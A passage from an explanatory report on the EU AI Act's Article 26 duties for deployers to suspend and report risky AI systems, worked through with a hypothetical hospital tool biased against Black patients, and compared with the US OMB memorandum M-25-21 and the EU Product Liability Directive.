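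Once the duty arises, the deployer must inform the provider or distributor and the relevant *market surveillance authority*, the national body that enforces product safety rules, "without undue delay". It must also suspend use. The provision does not clearly set a deadline for the suspension, but *The AI Act* (2025), a commentary for hospitals in a radiology journal, takes it to be immediate. That is the safer reading for a hospital, since a deployer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

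Deployers have a separate duty to report *serious incidents*. These include a death, serious harm to someone's health, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, if the system directly or indirectly led to it. The deployer must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A hospital may have to suspend a tool that has not yet hurt anyone, or report a death even if it has no reason to think the tool will cause another.

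### What counts as a risk, and who has to be able to see it

Article 79(1) uses the definition of risk from a 2019 EU regulation on product safety checks, but limits it to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the 2019 definition, a product presents a risk if its normal or foreseeable use could cause more harm than is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose.

Article 26(5) of the AI Act does not require a hospital to suspend a diagnostic tool for an error rate that everybody expected and accepted, since every such tool misses some cases. A deployer must suspend use on even weak evidence that harm is possible, but only if the harm would exceed an acceptable level. The Act does not define that level, which presumably depends on what the tool is for, how well it was supposed to work, and how staff would manage without it.

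Police forces do not have to report *sensitive operational data*, which is data about preventing or investigating crime that, if disclosed, could jeopardise criminal proceedings. A force could withhold a suspect's name or the footage from a live case, but it would be harder to withhold the error rate of its face search, because a general statistic rarely endangers a particular prosecution. The exception is for data, so it does not appear to excuse a force from suspending the system. If these rules had applied to the British police leaders who returned their match threshold to its old, lower setting, they would probably have had to tell a regulator about the bias first.

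Deployers must also assign human oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". According to the radiology commentary, clinicians must be free to override a prediction they disagree with. A nurse who is only allowed to acknowledge alerts lacks the authority, and one with forty patients may lack the support. In 2026 the EU weakened a separate rule on training in AI, so that employers need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level, but it left the requirement for overseers unchanged.

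### When the duties start to apply

These duties were due to apply to deployers from August 2026 for some systems and August 2027 for others. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | When Article 26 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as police face searches | From 2 December 2027 |
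| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market or in use on those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |
| Systems used only for military or national security purposes | Never |

The rule for existing systems leaves a large gap. A private hospital that installs a sepsis alert in 2027 may never come under Article 26 if the provider doesn't change the design. That gives the hospital and the provider a reason to avoid major updates, including ones that would make the alert more accurate. The last row means European armies will have no duty under the AI Act to suspend a targeting system like Lavender or Maven.

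Other laws apply even before the AI Act requires an organisation to suspend a harmful tool. A hospital that keeps using one in 2027, for example, can be negligent whether or not the Act's requirement has taken effect.

### A hospital whose tool misses more Black patients

Suppose a European hospital starts using a new medical device in 2029. The device is software that predicts which patients are about to develop breathing failure. It relies partly on fingertip oxygen sensors, which can overestimate oxygen levels in patients with dark skin. All the figures below are invented.

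To compare groups, the hospital has to use data on ethnic origin, which EU law tightly restricts. The 2026 regulation allows deployers to use such data where strictly necessary to detect bias, but expressly does not oblige them to look for it. A hospital that never makes the comparison may therefore never have an obvious reason to suspend use of the system. The English judges in *Bridges* required public bodies to investigate, so those bodies cannot rely on not having looked. In the EU, whether a hospital has to make the comparison will depend largely on what the provider's instructions require it to monitor.

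This hospital does check, and after two months it finds that the tool has flagged 80% of the white patients who developed breathing failure but only 6 of the 10 Black patients who did. A tool that flagged 80% of such cases in both groups would still flag six or fewer out of ten about one time in eight, so the gap could easily be chance. The hospital should examine the missed cases and ask the provider whether others have seen the same pattern, but it could reasonably argue that it does not yet have to suspend the tool.

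After six months, the tool has flagged 160 of 200 white patients (80%) and 22 of 40 Black patients (55%). If its true sensitivity were 80% for everybody, it would flag 22 or fewer of 40 patients only about three times in 10,000. The sensors are also a plausible explanation for the difference. The hospital now has reason to consider that proper use may put Black patients at risk, so it has to tell the provider and the authority, and on the plain wording of the law it has to suspend the tool.

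Other facts would change the answer. If the gap arose because one ward used a sensor type that the instructions forbid, the remedy would be to replace the sensors. If a patient died after the tool missed him in the second month, the hospital might have to report a serious incident at once, even though ten cases were too few to establish a pattern. According to the radiology commentary, safety reports may go to the existing medical device regulator and discrimination reports to a different authority, so this hospital might have to contact both.

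### How suspending the tool could cause harm

As with the sepsis alert, much depends on how nurses treat the patients whom the tool does not flag. Suppose nurses without the tool would find 60 of every 100 patients in time. With the tool, they respond to every alert. They also find 40% of the patients it misses if they keep checking everyone else, but only 5% if they rely on the absence of an alert.

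| Found in time, per 100 patients with breathing failure | Nurses alone | Tool, with full checks | Tool, with little checking of other patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patients | 60 | 88 | 81 |
| Black patients | 60 | 73 | 57 |

With full checks, the tool is unfair but helps both groups. Suspending it for six months would mean finding about 56 fewer white patients and five fewer Black patients in time, so a suspension meant to protect Black patients would harm them too. The same problem arose in the surgical navigation example.

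In the last column, the tool leaves Black patients slightly worse off than they would be without it. If the hospital suspended it, about one more Black patient would be found in time over six months, but about 42 fewer white patients would be. The best response is to keep the alerts and restore full checks on patients who don't have an alert, which moves the hospital to the middle column and helps everybody.

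It is unclear whether Article 26(5) permits this. It requires the deployer to suspend "the use of that system" and does not mention suspending only part of it. The hospital could argue that the dangerous use is relying on the absence of an alert, and that it has stopped doing that. It could also argue that a tool that improves care for every group does not exceed an acceptable level of risk, so the duty to suspend never arose. The second argument fits the 2019 definition well, but it leaves the judgment to a deployer that may find the tool convenient or profitable. If regulators accept it, they should at least ask for measurements of how patients without alerts fare, because the hospital's case depends on them.

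Switching the tool off only for Black patients would be a bad compromise if they benefit from its alerts. It would deny them a useful service because of their ethnicity and would probably invite a discrimination claim.

The AI Act also does not specify how strong the evidence has to be. A hospital that suspended use of a system after two months would often be reacting to chance, but waiting for three years of data would leave patients exposed to any real fault. Requiring a fixed level of statistical significance would be a poor solution, because evidence of harm to small groups takes longest to reach it, so those groups would wait longest for protection.

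Article 26 also sets no conditions for restarting. The deployer seems free to resume once it no longer has reason to consider the tool risky, and the article does not require the authority's approval. If an authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can give the company responsible at most 15 working days to correct it, but the authority has no fixed deadline for answering the hospital that reported the problem. The hospital might want to run the corrected software silently and compare its predictions with what happens to patients. This should count as a suspension because nobody would act on the output, but the text leaves this unclear.

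The European Commission may answer some of these questions in guidelines on Article 26, which the 2026 regulation requires it to issue. According to Duball, in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, the draft guidelines the Commission published in May 2026 help companies decide whether a system is high-risk, which is a different question from when to suspend one.

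### When US federal agencies must discontinue a system

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rules cover *high-impact* AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. They would normally cover a veterans' hospital that uses software to help diagnose patients, or federal police who use face recognition to identify suspects. They do not cover local police, private companies or national security systems.

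Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before use, an assessment of the system's likely effects, continuous monitoring, trained human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency that cannot comply has to stop using the system. If a system performs poorly, the agency needs a plan to stop using it until the problem is corrected. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk, it must "safely discontinue" use.

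The word "safely" lets an agency arrange a replacement before it switches anything off. Stopping can also do harm, so the memorandum allows an agency's chief AI officer to waive a minimum practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical work. The officer has to give reasons in writing and report the waiver to the budget office. These rules would give the invented hospital a much clearer way to keep the tool running with extra checks, because it could explain why suspension would endanger patients.

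The memorandum's weakness is enforcement, because the agency that wants to keep the system also judges whether it performs well enough and whether to grant the waiver. The memorandum gives an injured patient no right to sue, and a later administration can replace it without asking Congress. A European deployer has to notify an outside authority, which can investigate and order the system off the market.

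### Providers that keep control through updates

Neither Article 26 nor the American memorandum provides for compensation. In the EU, an injured patient may be able to claim from the provider under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, without requiring the patient to prove carelessness.

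Manufacturers have traditionally had a defence if the defect probably did not exist when they sold the product. The directive removes that defence where the defect comes from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A provider counts as keeping control if it can supply updates, itself or through someone else, as the providers of most systems described in the earlier sections can.

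Control also affects whether the provider can claim that a defect was undiscoverable. A manufacturer can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. For a provider that can still update its software, knowledge available after the sale also counts. Suppose the hospital reports the gap between Black and white patients in March, and the provider could correct it in April but does nothing. If the tool then misses a patient in August, the provider cannot defend itself by showing that the problem was undiscoverable when it sold the tool, because the hospital's report shows that it was discoverable by March.

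The patient still has to prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the injury, although a court can presume either point if it is likely to be true and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover discrimination or a loss of privacy by itself, so a customer thrown out of a shop after a false face match would usually have to rely on other laws.
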